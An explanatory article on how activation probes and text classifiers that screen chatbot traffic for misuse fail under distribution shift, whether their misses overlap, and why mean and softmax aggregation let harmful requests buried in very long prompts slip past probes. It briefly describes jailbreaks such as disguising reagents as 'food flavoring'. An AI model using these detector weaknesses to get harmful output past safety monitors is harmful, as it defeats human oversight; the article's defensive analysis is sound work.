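# How activation probes and output classifiers fail under distribution shift, and whether they fail independently

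## What do activation probes and output classifiers read, and how is their accuracy compared?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, can help users plan crimes. Companies train these models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that the model answers it anyway. The companies therefore run detectors alongside the model to score each conversation. When the score is high enough, the company's software blocks the reply or sends the conversation to a stricter check.

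A text classifier is a separate model that classifies written text. An activation probe is a far smaller classifier that takes as input the numbers that the chatbot's own model computes internally as it runs. Developers train or tune both on sample conversations, and both lose accuracy when real conversations differ systematically from the samples, which researchers call distribution shift. For example, a prompt may be far longer than any in the training data, or be written in another language or in code. Probes and text classifiers lose different amounts of accuracy in these cases, so they may not fail on the same conversations.

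Much of the public evidence comes from two papers from January 2026. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al.) describes work at Google DeepMind, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al.) describes the system at Anthropic.

### What a probe reads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list using information from the tokens before it, and the last layer's output determines the next token. The lists that the layers produce are called activations. Because they depend on context, the word "synthesize" has different activations in a question about nylon than in one about nerve gas. The model must compute activations to produce an answer, and the software ordinarily discards them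 afterwards.

A linear probe turns the activations at one token into a score in two steps. Call the activations x₁ to xₙ. The probe holds one weight for each of them, plus a constant b, and computes a weighted sum:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

It then passes z through the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A z of 0 gives 0.5, a z of 3 gives about 0.95 and a z of −3 gives about 0.05. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until p is near 1 on examples labeled "harmful" and near 0 on the rest. It does not change the chatbot's model.

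This gives one score per token, whereas the company needs one verdict per conversation. The rule that gets from the many scores to the one is the aggregation. The plainest rule is to average over all tokens, and Kramár and colleagues use it as a baseline. Cunningham and colleagues instead keep a running average while the model writes and flag the conversation if that average ever gets too high. The two groups also read different places. Google's probes take activations from a single layer in the middle of the stack; Anthropic's takes them from every layer, and it let more attacks through when the researchers gave it fewer. (Google's better probes are not linear, either. They pass the activations through a small neural network first. They still count as activation probes, since what makes a probe is where its input comes from.)

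Probes are attractive because they take so little computation that a company can run them on all of its traffic. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the small 4-billion-parameter Gemma as a text classifier needs about 8 billion.

### What a text classifier reads

A user might ask for instructions for making a toxic chemical and tell the model to call every reagent a "food flavoring" in its reply. An output-only classifier reads the response without the prompt, so it receives something resembling a recipe. An exchange classifier reads the prompt too, and its input therefore includes the instruction to rename the reagents. Attackers used substitutions like this to get past Anthropic's previous system, which paired a prompt classifier with an output-only classifier.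 Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier because of such attacks.

The third term, prompted classifier, describes how developers make the detector. They give a general language model an instruction asking whether a text is harmful, followed by the text, and use its answer. They don't train the model for this task. The text can be a prompt, a response or both.

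In Anthropic's newer system, a probe screens the "food flavoring" request first. It scores each token from the activations while Claude processes the prompt and writes its reply. If the running score passes a first limit, the system sends the conversation to an exchange classifier, which Anthropic made by further training Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model. The exchange classifier scores the conversation afresh from its text. The system then combines the two scores and cuts the reply off if the combined score passes a second limit. This arrangement, in which a detector that takes little compute screens everything and passes on only some of it, is called a cascade. When Anthropic ran this cascade on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025, the probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic and the whole system refused 0.05%.

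When Claude writes "food flavoring", its activations at those words depend on everything earlier in the conversation, including the instruction that set up the code. A probe on the response therefore has indirect access to the prompt, so the closest comparison among text classifiers is the exchange classifier, which reads both prompt and response. If a probe caught a disguised reply that an output-only classifier missed, the reason might be that activations are more informative than text, or merely that the probe had access to the prompt while the classifier didn't.

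### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful cases that a detector fails to flag. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The detector flags any case that scores above a threshold, so raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

Here are invented results for two detectors that have scored the same 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts.

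| Detector and threshold | Harmful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0.5 | 90 of 100 | 50 of 1,000 | 10% | 5% |
| A at 0.9 | 70 of 100 | 1 of 1,000 | 30% | 0.1% |
| B at 0.5 | 80 of 100 | 1 of 1,000 | 20% | 0.1% |

A miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate that goes with it, so a fair comparison holds one of the two fixed. With both thresholds at 0.5, A misses half as many attacks as B but interrupts fifty times as many harmless users. Changing only A's threshold, to 0.9, makes the two detectors interrupt harmless users equally often, and A then misses 30 attacks to B's 20.

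The low end of the false-alarm scale matters most commercially because nearly all traffic is harmless. Over a million harmless conversations, a false-alarm rate of 5% means 50,000 interruptions, while a rate of 0.1% means 1,000.

Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of harmful cases caught against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. False-alarm rates below 10% take up only a tenth of the horizontal axis, so most of the area describes settings that no company would use. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, which describes Anthropic's 2025 forerunner to the newer system,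 Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore used a logarithmic axis and counted only false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%.

Attack success rate differs from miss rate because it is the share of attempted attacks that get a harmful answer past every defence, including the model's own refusals. Detector B missed 20 attacks in 100, a miss rate of 20%. If the model refuses 12 of those 20, the attack success rate is 8%. Counting rules also vary. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as stopped if the detector fires at any point during the reply, even late in it, and they note that this may understate the success rate.

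Companies move the threshold in practice. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it gave the model's cybersecurity classifiers a wider "safety margin" than those of earlier models, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic accepted blocking more requests from innocent users to be more confident that harmful ones would not pass. A difference between Fable 5's miss rate and an older model's would therefore reflect the choice of threshold as well as the quality of the classifiers.

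### What the two papers of January 2026 compared

Kramár and colleagues studied one kind of misuse, help with cyberattacks, and examined only the user's input, which could include earlier turns of the conversation. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with prompted classifiers built from Gemini Flash Lite, Flash and Pro. The training data contained short prompts and multi-turn conversations. The test data also included very long prompts, known jailbreaks and attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories, none of which were in the probes' training data. The paper reports nine separate error rates for each detector, which makes it the more useful paper for finding where each detector fails.

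The group chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted error on separate validation data. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a miss, and a miss counted two and a half times as much as a false alarm on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Those weights are reasonable for a product, but they make the overall error a poor guide to missed attacks. The simplest linear probe missed 70% of the known jailbreaks, yet its overall error was about 6%.

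The prompted classifiers return a verdict directly, so they have no threshold to set, and the effect is visible even on short prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of short attacks, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16.0%. On harmless lookalikes, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, Flash raised a false alarm 14.1% of the time and Pro only 6.7%. Pro seems more reluctant to call anything an attack, so its higher miss rate alone doesn't show that it is the weaker detector. The probe that the group selected for further experiments had Flash's miss rate and Pro's false-alarm rate on these two sets, but it flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, compared with 0.3% for Flash and 0.2% for Pro. Those differences matter because the volume of such traffic is high. The group says the error bars on the overall comparison are wide, so the ranking of close competitors should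 carry little weight.

Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and compared it with two exchange classifiers on the topic of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier was fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other from an internal model about a third of its size. Fine-tuning means further training on examples of the task, which Google's prompted classifiers did not have. The test set was about 7,000 exchanges by red-teamers, people whose job is to attack the system, and it excluded any red-teamer whose work was used in training. The researchers cut every exchange to at most 20,000 tokens.

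This comparison holds the false-alarm rate fixed by setting each detector's threshold so that it refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. At that setting, attacks succeeded against the probe about 1.4% of the time, less often than against the smaller exchange classifier and only slightly more often than against the Haiku one. Yet the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Equal false-alarm rates on everyday chat evidently do not guarantee equal rates on chemistry questions, and the users who ask those questions are the ones these detectors are most likely to interrupt.

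Neither paper compares a probe with an output-only classifier under distribution shift. Google's text classifiers read inputs, while Anthropic's read the prompt and response together. The Anthropic paper includes output-only classification only as part of the older system, which it compares with an exchange classifier, not with a probe. Neither paper reports results by language. Error rates from the two papers cannot be compared with each other because the papers differ in the type of misuse, the text being classified, how the text classifier was prepared, and how thresholds were set.

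### Where probes are in use, and the claim about them

Probes were in production use by late 2026. Kramár and colleagues report that Google had deployed probes for cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, describes a probe that screens all traffic and escalates whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity. The system then combines the probe's verdict with that of a separately trained language model to decide whether to block the traffic. SC Media had reported the same two-stage design for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, as having "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards", a phrase that doesn't specify whether the safeguards include a probe.

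Cost explains much of this, but Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, also describes the probe and the exchange classifier as complementary, each detecting things that the other cannot. If that is right, using both gives more protection than either detector's miss rate suggests. Two detectors that each miss one attack in ten will together miss far fewer if they mostly miss different attacks, but the second adds nothing if they miss the same ones.

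Probes and output classifiers could plausibly fail independently or together. They read different material, and Anthropic argues that an attacker who can trick a model's final output will find its internal states much harder to manipulate. But Cunningham and colleagues warned in 2025 that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they sit inside the model under attack. Training also makes the detectors more alike. Anthropic's probe learned from the same pool of examples as the exchange classifiers, labelled by another text classifier, so none of them trained on kinds of misuse missing from that pool. A developer can fill such a gap in the training data, but can't train away a shared difficulty, meaning a property of the input that makes it hard for any detector. The two problems can produce the same miss rates, so those rates alone may not show which one is responsible.

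## What would show that two detectors fail independently?

Suppose a probe misses 10% of harmful conversations and an exchange classifier misses 20%. If either detector can stop a reply on its own, an attack gets through only when both miss it. The share of attacks that both miss, called the joint miss rate, can't be calculated from the two separate rates alone.

Two detectors fail independently if knowing that one missed an attack does not change the chance that the other missed it too. Suppose a probe misses 10% of attacks and a classifier misses 20%. If they fail independently, the classifier will miss 20% of the attacks that the probe misses, so 2% of all attacks will get past both. But if the classifier misses every attack that the probe misses, 10% will get past both, and if it catches all of them, none will.

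Write p and c for the two miss rates and j for the joint miss rate. A case that both detectors miss counts towards each one's misses, so j cannot exceed the smaller of p and c. There is sometimes a floor as well. If a probe misses 70% of cases and a classifier misses 60%, they must have at least 30% in common, because there are too few cases for their misses to stay apart. In general:

max(0, p + c − 1) ≤ j ≤ min(p, c)

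Independence is a single point in that range, j = p × c. Here are three invented results for the same 1,000 harmful cases.

| | No overlap | Independent | Heavy overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both miss | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Only the probe misses | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Only the classifier misses | 200 | 180 | 120 |
| Neither misses | 700 | 720 | 780 |

In every column, the probe misses 100 attacks and the classifier misses 200. Yet adding the probe to the classifier cuts the number of successful attacks from 200 to 0, 20 or 80, depending on the column. The separate rates, which are all that Google published for its detectors, are not enough to determine which column applies.

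The arithmetic is different in a strict cascade, where the software blocks a reply only when the probe flags it and the classifier then confirms. An attack succeeds when either detector misses it, so the share that succeeds is p + c − j. That share is 30% if the detectors' misses don't overlap and 22% if they overlap heavily, so overlap helps the defender. Anthropic's cascade is less strict because its final decision combines the two scores.

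### Overlap within and between kinds of input

The real joint miss rate minus p × c is the covariance of the misses. It is positive when the detectors miss the same cases more often than they would by chance. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) splits this covariance into two parts for pairs of programs that do the same job, and the same algebra works for detectors.

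Sort the harmful cases into kinds, such as long prompts and encoded prompts. Let w be the share of cases that belong to a given kind, and let pₖ, cₖ and jₖ be the three miss rates within that kind. Then, summing over the kinds:

j = p × c + Σ w (jₖ − pₖcₖ) + Σ w (pₖ − p)(cₖ − c)

The first sum is the average covariance within each kind of prompt. It is positive if the detectors tend to miss the same prompts within a kind, such as the same encoded prompts. The second sum is the covariance of the two miss rates across kinds. It is positive if the probe and the classifier have higher miss rates on the same kinds.

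Suppose the 1,000 cases consist of 800 ordinary prompts and 200 encoded ones. Each pair of numbers in the table below gives the misses on ordinary prompts and then on encoded ones. The overall miss rates are still 10% and 20%.

| Invented case | Probe misses | Classifier misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: same weak spot, independent within each kind | 40 + 60 | 80 + 120 | 4 + 36 = 40 |
| B: different weak spots, independent within each kind | 40 + 60 | 180 + 20 | 9 + 6 = 15 |
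| C: different weak spots, as much overlap as possible within each kind | 40 + 60 | 180 + 20 | 40 + 20 = 60 |

In case A, the detectors fail independently within ordinary prompts and within encoded prompts, but they share 40 misses where overall independence predicts 20. The extra 20 come entirely from the second sum, because both detectors do worse on encoded text. In case B, the probe does worse on encoded text and the classifier does better, so the second sum is negative and the shared misses fall to 15.

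Case C has the same miss rates as case B for each kind of input, but four times as many shared misses. So when researchers find that one detector fails on long prompts and the other doesn't, they learn only about the second sum. The first sum could still take any value that the bounds allow within each kind. Littlewood and colleagues expected the first sum to be positive for programs, because a narrow class of inputs would tend to pose similar problems to both sets of designers.

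The two sums can also cancel. If the first sum adds 5 shared misses and the second removes 5, the detectors share exactly 20 misses and look independent on this mix of cases. But attackers choose the mix, and the detectors would stop looking independent as soon as it changed. In case A, only 4% of the attacks get past both detectors, but an attacker who encodes everything gets 18% past both.

The amount of covariance within kinds depends on how finely the cases are sorted. Sorting encoded prompts by cipher may move some of the covariance from the first sum to the second. If every case were its own kind, the first sum would be zero for detectors that always give the same verdict on the same input. A claim that detectors fail independently within kinds therefore needs a list of the kinds.

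### The experiment with separately written programs

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with safety-critical software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a few moderately reliable programs make one extremely reliable system. Most of the case for the method depended on that assumption. Knight and Leveson tested it directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

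Knight and Leveson gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine the same specification for a simple anti-missile program that uses radar reflections to determine whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the task with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared every answer with that of a reference program.

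The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. This happened on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Every common fault the researchers had analysed involved programs from both universities, so shared classes or teachers could not explain those faults.

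Two of the mistakes show that programs with the same fault can fail together often or rarely. Several programmers had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, and more than one forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times. The first failed on every input where the second did, so the overlap reached its upper bound, min(p, c). Four other programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Each failed between 71 and 206 times for this reason, but the fault made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times.

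Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. Knight and Leveson quote them at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that students working casually on a small problem, with too little testing, had not practised the method properly. In an experiment at UCLA with six programs, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance, and they thought a rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults in the Knight and Leveson programs too.

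Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't measure how often programs fail together. Many of the joint failures in their own experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the program. They found no test of independence in the UCLA work. They also pointed to a NASA experiment with 20 programs, whose analysts, including one of the critics, also rejected independence. Their argument is much stronger than their critics' on the narrow question of independence. Neither side had run the controlled comparison that would settle the separate question of whether a stricter process would have reduced the overlap.

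Littlewood and colleagues note that systems of three programs voting by majority were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs in the same experiment. But some of the trios were worse than some of the single programs, so the average is weak evidence about any particular combination.

### Why uneven difficulty is enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why programs might fail together even if their authors never communicate. Imagine all the programs that people might write to a given specification. Let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x, which makes it a measure of how hard that input is. Two programs drawn separately from this population both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs gives:

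chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what independence predicts. The variance is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. So if some inputs are harder than others, two programs will on average fail together more often than independence predicts.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each lands tails 40% of the time, and under another, equally common, each lands tails 60% of the time. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if they were independent, both would land tails in 25% of tosses. In fact both land tails 16% of the time under the first condition and 36% under the second, which averages to 26%. When one coin lands tails, the second condition is slightly more likely to hold, so the other coin is slightly more likely to land tails too.

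The effect grows when failures are rare and fall on a few hard inputs. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, a program fails on 0.58% of inputs, and two programs both fail on 0.37%. If the failures were independent, both would fail on only about 0.003% of inputs, less than a hundredth as many.

Eckhardt and Lee's result is an average over possible pairs, and they point out that a particular pair might fail on entirely different inputs. Their model also draws both programs from the same population, which poorly describes a probe and a text classifier. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to programs built by different methods. Each method has its own measure of how difficult an input is, and the covariance of the two measures replaces the variance. If inputs that are hard for one method tend to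 be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair fails together less often than independence predicts.

The nearest precedent for a probe and a text classifier is a protection system in which one program reads temperature and the other reads pressure. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (1999) analysed this case in *A note on reliability estimation of functionally diverse systems*. They granted the most favourable assumption, that the two programs fail independently at any given combination of temperature and pressure. The programs may still not fail independently overall, because temperature and pressure come from the same event and are unlikely to vary independently, so conditions that are hard for one program may well coincide with conditions that are hard for the other. Littlewood and colleagues thought positive correlation likely and still recommended the design.

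A probe reads activations and an output classifier reads text, but these inputs are closely tied because the model computes its activations from the text. The difference in inputs is a good reason to hope that the detectors' failures overlap less, but it can't establish that they fail independently.

### What the rival explanations predict

If the probe and the classifier have different miss rates on different kinds of input, one possible cause is a readout fault, where a detector's input contains enough information to reveal the harm but the detector loses that information when it computes a score. For example, a probe that averages over every token might miss a short harmful passage in a very long prompt.

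| Explanation | Pattern of misses | What further work would change |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | The joint miss rate is p × c within each kind, and the two miss rates do not rise together across kinds | Each detector can improve, and the joint rate stays at p × c |
| Shared training-data gap | Both detectors do badly on the same kind | Training both on that kind reduces both miss rates |
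| Different training-data gaps | Each does badly on a kind that the other handles | Training each on the kind it lacked reduces the divergence |
| Shared difficulty | Both tend to miss the same cases | Both still miss those cases after training on similar ones |
| Readout fault in one detector | One does badly on a kind and the other may not | A new scoring method helps, even with the old training data |

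More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Miss rates alone often can't distinguish different gaps in the detectors' training data from a readout fault, since both make the rates diverge. They also often can't show whether both detectors miss the same inputs because of a shared gap in training data or because those inputs are hard for both.

Two detectors can miss different inputs only because their training sets have different gaps, and that advantage may not last. Suppose a company trained its probe on many encoded prompts and few long ones, and its classifier on many long prompts and few encoded ones. Each detector would catch many of the prompts the other missed, but two probes trained on those sets might do the same. If the company then trained both detectors on both kinds of prompt, this difference could disappear. The joint miss rate would probably fall, but the detectors'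 remaining misses might overlap more than before.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. They similarly hypothesized, as one possible explanation, that compilers and testing tend to catch the mistakes peculiar to one program, which would leave the mistakes that many programmers make because the problem is difficult.

The most informative experiment is to retrain both detectors with the same added examples of a troublesome kind, then test them on new cases of that kind. If the misses persist, shared difficulty becomes more likely, but a linear probe may be too limited to learn the distinction, or there may have been too few examples. Testing a third, very different detector on the same cases would help rule out these other explanations. To test for a suspected readout fault, researchers would leave the training data unchanged and change only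 how the probe combines its scores.

### Measuring the overlap

Testing whether two detectors fail independently requires a record of whether each one caught each harmful case. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) collects ten statistics that can be calculated from such records. The simplest is the double-fault rate, the share of cases that both detectors get wrong. On harmful cases only, this is the joint miss rate j.

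The double-fault rate tells a company how many attacks would get past both detectors, but it mixes overlap with quality. Two excellent detectors have a low rate even if they miss exactly the same cases. The correlation coefficient for yes-or-no outcomes, usually written φ (phi), corrects for this:

φ = (j − p × c) / √(p(1 − p) × c(1 − c))

The coefficient φ is zero when the misses are independent, positive when they overlap more than expected by chance, and negative when they overlap less. For the three columns of the first table, φ is about −0.17, 0 and 0.5. It reaches 1 only if the two detectors miss exactly the same cases, so its maximum is below 1 when their miss rates differ. With miss rates of 10% and 20%, the maximum is about 0.67.

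A low φ alone doesn't make a detector useful, because a detector that flags cases at random fails independently of every other detector. Kuncheva and Whitaker themselves came to doubt that measures of diversity help much in building good teams of classifiers. For a company choosing a second detector, j at an acceptable false-alarm rate matters more than φ, though φ helps explain j.

Independence is also harder to check when both detectors rarely miss. If each misses 1% of attacks and they fail independently, both will miss the same attack about once in 10,000. A test set the size of Anthropic's, with about 7,000 exchanges, would then contain fewer than one shared miss on average. Finding none would therefore be weak evidence of independence, although finding ten would be strong evidence against it. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*,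 Butler and Finelli argued that software whose failures can kill must fail so rarely that no experiment can justify assuming that separate versions fail independently.

Anthropic reports a rank correlation between the scores of its probe and classifiers. This measures how closely two detectors' scores agree on the order of all the cases, not whether the detectors miss the same ones. Which cases a detector misses depends on its threshold, but the rank correlation doesn't. The correlation is also affected by the order of cases that both detectors catch easily.

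The rank correlation between two detectors doesn't show how many misses they share. Suppose each detector ranks the same 1,000 harmful cases and misses the 100 it ranks lowest. If their rankings are identical except that the second swaps the lowest 100, as a block, with the next 100, the rank correlation is about 0.99, but they share no misses. If both rank the same 100 cases lowest and order the other 900 in unrelated ways, the correlation is only about 0.27, but they share every miss.

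## Why do very long prompts defeat some probes and some language-model classifiers?

Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough to hold several code repositories. In a prompt that long, a harmful request may take up only one token in several thousand. Kramár and colleagues found that, on such prompts, their simplest linear probe missed almost every attack, a standard attention probe missed most, and one of their three prompted classifiers missed more than half. Other detectors in the same experiment missed only a few percent. Much of the difference between the probes comes from how each one combines its scores.

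### Google's long prompts

The researchers built the attacks from short requests for help with cyberattacks. For each request, Gemini listed several related GitHub repositories from memory, and the researchers kept those whose licences allowed reuse. They then put the request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository. They made harmless long prompts in much the same way from ordinary coding requests, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit.

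The group trained all but one of the probes only on short prompts. The training set for these probes had about 3,200 examples, and its attacks were all shorter than 10,000 tokens. The group also used short prompts to choose the probes' thresholds.

The paper lists 2,147 long attacks, but the researchers excluded 1,711 of them because their requests also appeared in the short training data, which left 436. The published miss rates suggest that the test used even fewer, because all but one of the rates correspond to a whole number of misses out of 231. For example, 99.13% is 229 misses and 3.03% is seven. If every request appears in all three positions, those 231 prompts contain only 77 different requests. The largest gaps between detectors are far too big to be due to chance, but a gap of seven misses could be.

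The probe trained on long prompts is the exception. Its miss rate is inconsistent with 231 cases, and its false-alarm rate is inconsistent with the 812 harmless prompts used for the other detectors. A different member of the team ran that experiment, so the test cases probably differed slightly.

The detectors that worked on long prompts missed a smaller share of long attacks than of short ones, but this may not be because of length. The long attacks used a separate set of requests, which may have been easier to recognise. Gemini also selected the code to match the request, so the code around a harmful request may itself have looked suspicious.

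### How a probe turns many scores into one

Google's probes combine the raw scores z from all tokens before applying the sigmoid, so a combined score of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half.

In an invented example, a prompt has 900,000 tokens, and 100 consecutive tokens make up a harmful request. The probe gives each harmful token a raw score of 8 and every other token −2, and it flags the prompt if the combined score is above 0. For comparison, a short prompt contains the same 100 harmful tokens and only 100 others.

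With the mean as the rule:

combined score = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / n

The short prompt scores 3, so the probe flags it. The long one scores −1.9989, while a long prompt with no harmful request would score −2. Ordinary differences between repositories would be much larger than this 0.001 gap, so lowering the threshold wouldn't help. Each harmful token would need a score of about 18,000 to bring the average up to 0.

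An attention probe tries to avoid this by learning which tokens matter. It computes a second number at each token, the attention score a, and takes a weighted average:

combined score = (eᵃ¹z₁ + eᵃ²z₂ + … + eᵃⁿzₙ) / (eᵃ¹ + eᵃ² + … + eᵃⁿ)

Softmax converts the attention scores into these weights. The weights always add up to 1, so every token takes some weight away from the rest. Suppose the harmful tokens have attention scores 5.7 higher than the others, which gives each of them about 300 times as much weight. In the short prompt, the harmful request gets 99.7% of the weight and the combined score is nearly 8. In the long prompt, the other 899,900 tokens take most of the weight, leaving the request with only 3.2%, and the combined score falls to −1.7.

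The figure of 5.7 is realistic for attention inside a language model. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) fed about 4,000 tokens of code to the small Gemma 2B model. The gap between the highest and lowest attention scores averaged 5.7 across the model's attention heads, which each compute their own set of weights, and ranged from 2.3 to 14.8. A probe's own attention could have a different gap.

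How large would the gap need to be? If k tokens out of n have attention scores higher than the rest by Δ, they keep at least a share c of the weight when:

Δ ≥ ln(c / (1 − c)) + ln((n − k) / k)

For the harmful request to keep half the weight in the long prompt, Δ must be at least 9.1. Making a prompt ten times longer raises this minimum by about 2.3. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives this logarithmic growth for softmax and analyses a replacement that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. With that replacement, Δ doesn't need to grow with length.

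Probes can have several attention heads too, and Google's usually have ten. Adding heads doesn't necessarily make a probe more focused. EleutherAI compared attention probes with one, two and eight heads and found that the weights generally spread more evenly as the number of heads rose, though how much depended heavily on the dataset.

Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe drops the averaging altogether. Each head takes its highest value anywhere in the prompt, and the probe adds up these values:

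combined score = (highest z from head 1) + (highest z from head 2) + …

With one head, both the short and the long prompt score 8, however much code surrounds the request. But a maximum can rise as tokens are added and can never fall, so each extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token has a chance q of scoring above the threshold, and the tokens are independent, the chance of a false alarm on a harmless prompt of n tokens is:

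1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is one in a million, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens triggers a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens does so 59% of the time. To keep the false alarm rate on the longer prompt to 1%, q would have to be about one in 90 million. The actual increase would probably be smaller, because neighbouring tokens have similar contexts and so aren't independent.

A compromise is to average over short stretches and take the highest average. McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, introduced this rule, the maximum of rolling means. With a window of ten tokens:

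combined score = highest value of (zₜ₋₉ + … + zₜ) / 10 at any position t

A window inside the harmful request still averages 8. A single stray token that scores 8 among nine that score −2 produces an average of −1, so it causes no false alarm. Google's version uses attention weights within each window, which weakens this protection against false alarms somewhat, because a stray token with a high attention score can dominate its window.

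### What the detectors missed and what they flagged

The table shows Google's results. The rate for short attacks is there to show how each detector performs when length is not a problem.

| Detector | Misses, short attacks | Misses, long attacks | False alarms, long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
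| Attention probe, softmax | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, switched to a hard maximum after training | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Rolling-attention probe (the group's selected probe) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.2% |
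| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 13.42% | 0.2% |

The mean and softmax probes failed as the arithmetic predicts, with many misses and hardly any false alarms. The attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed 203 of the 231 attacks. With the stricter thresholds that the paper reports in an appendix, it again flagged no harmless long prompts and missed 92% of the attacks. The paper's text says that softmax weighting makes this probe flag too many long prompts, but that is probably a mistake. The paper also explains that a hard maximum prevents dilution when the harmful part of a prompt is small, which fits the results.

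This kind of miss is a particular problem in a cascade such as Google's, which runs the language model only when the probe's score falls in an uncertain middle range. A diluted attack can score almost the same as harmless code, so the cascade would treat it as harmless without running the language model.

Probes that use a hard maximum have the opposite problem. The 20-head MultiMax probe caught every long attack, but it also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, so it would probably have caught most of the attacks even if the harmful request had no effect on its score. The same probe raised false alarms on only 1.1% of short coding prompts, so a company that tested it only on those would miss the problem. The 82% may not be typical of the method, because results for some probes of this type varied widely with the random starting values used in training, and the researchers chose among 100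 such starts without using any long prompts.

The linear probe with a running average follows a design from Anthropic's 2025 work. Its average gives half the weight to the newest token, so it does little to smooth out a stray score. In the invented example, a single token that scores 8 after a run of −2s would raise the average to 3, enough for a false alarm. This may explain why the probe flagged 13.55% of harmless long prompts. That rate doesn't show how Anthropic's newer probe would do on prompts this long, and Anthropic tested the newer probe only on much shorter exchanges.

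### Two repairs for the probe

Two of Google's results come close to the test for a readout fault, which changes only the aggregation rule. The running-average probe is trained exactly like the mean probe, and its different rule is applied only after training. It missed 1.73% of long attacks, compared with 99.13% for the mean probe. Replacing the attention probe's softmax with a hard maximum after training cut its miss rate from 87.88% to zero.

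Both changes also produced many more false alarms, so some of the improvement could come from flagging more of everything. At the stricter thresholds, however, the attention probe with a hard maximum missed 2.2% of long attacks and flagged only 3.8% of harmless long prompts. A detector that flagged prompts at random would have to flag nearly all of them to miss so few attacks. The activations must therefore contain enough information to separate most attacks from harmless prompts, and softmax averaging loses it.

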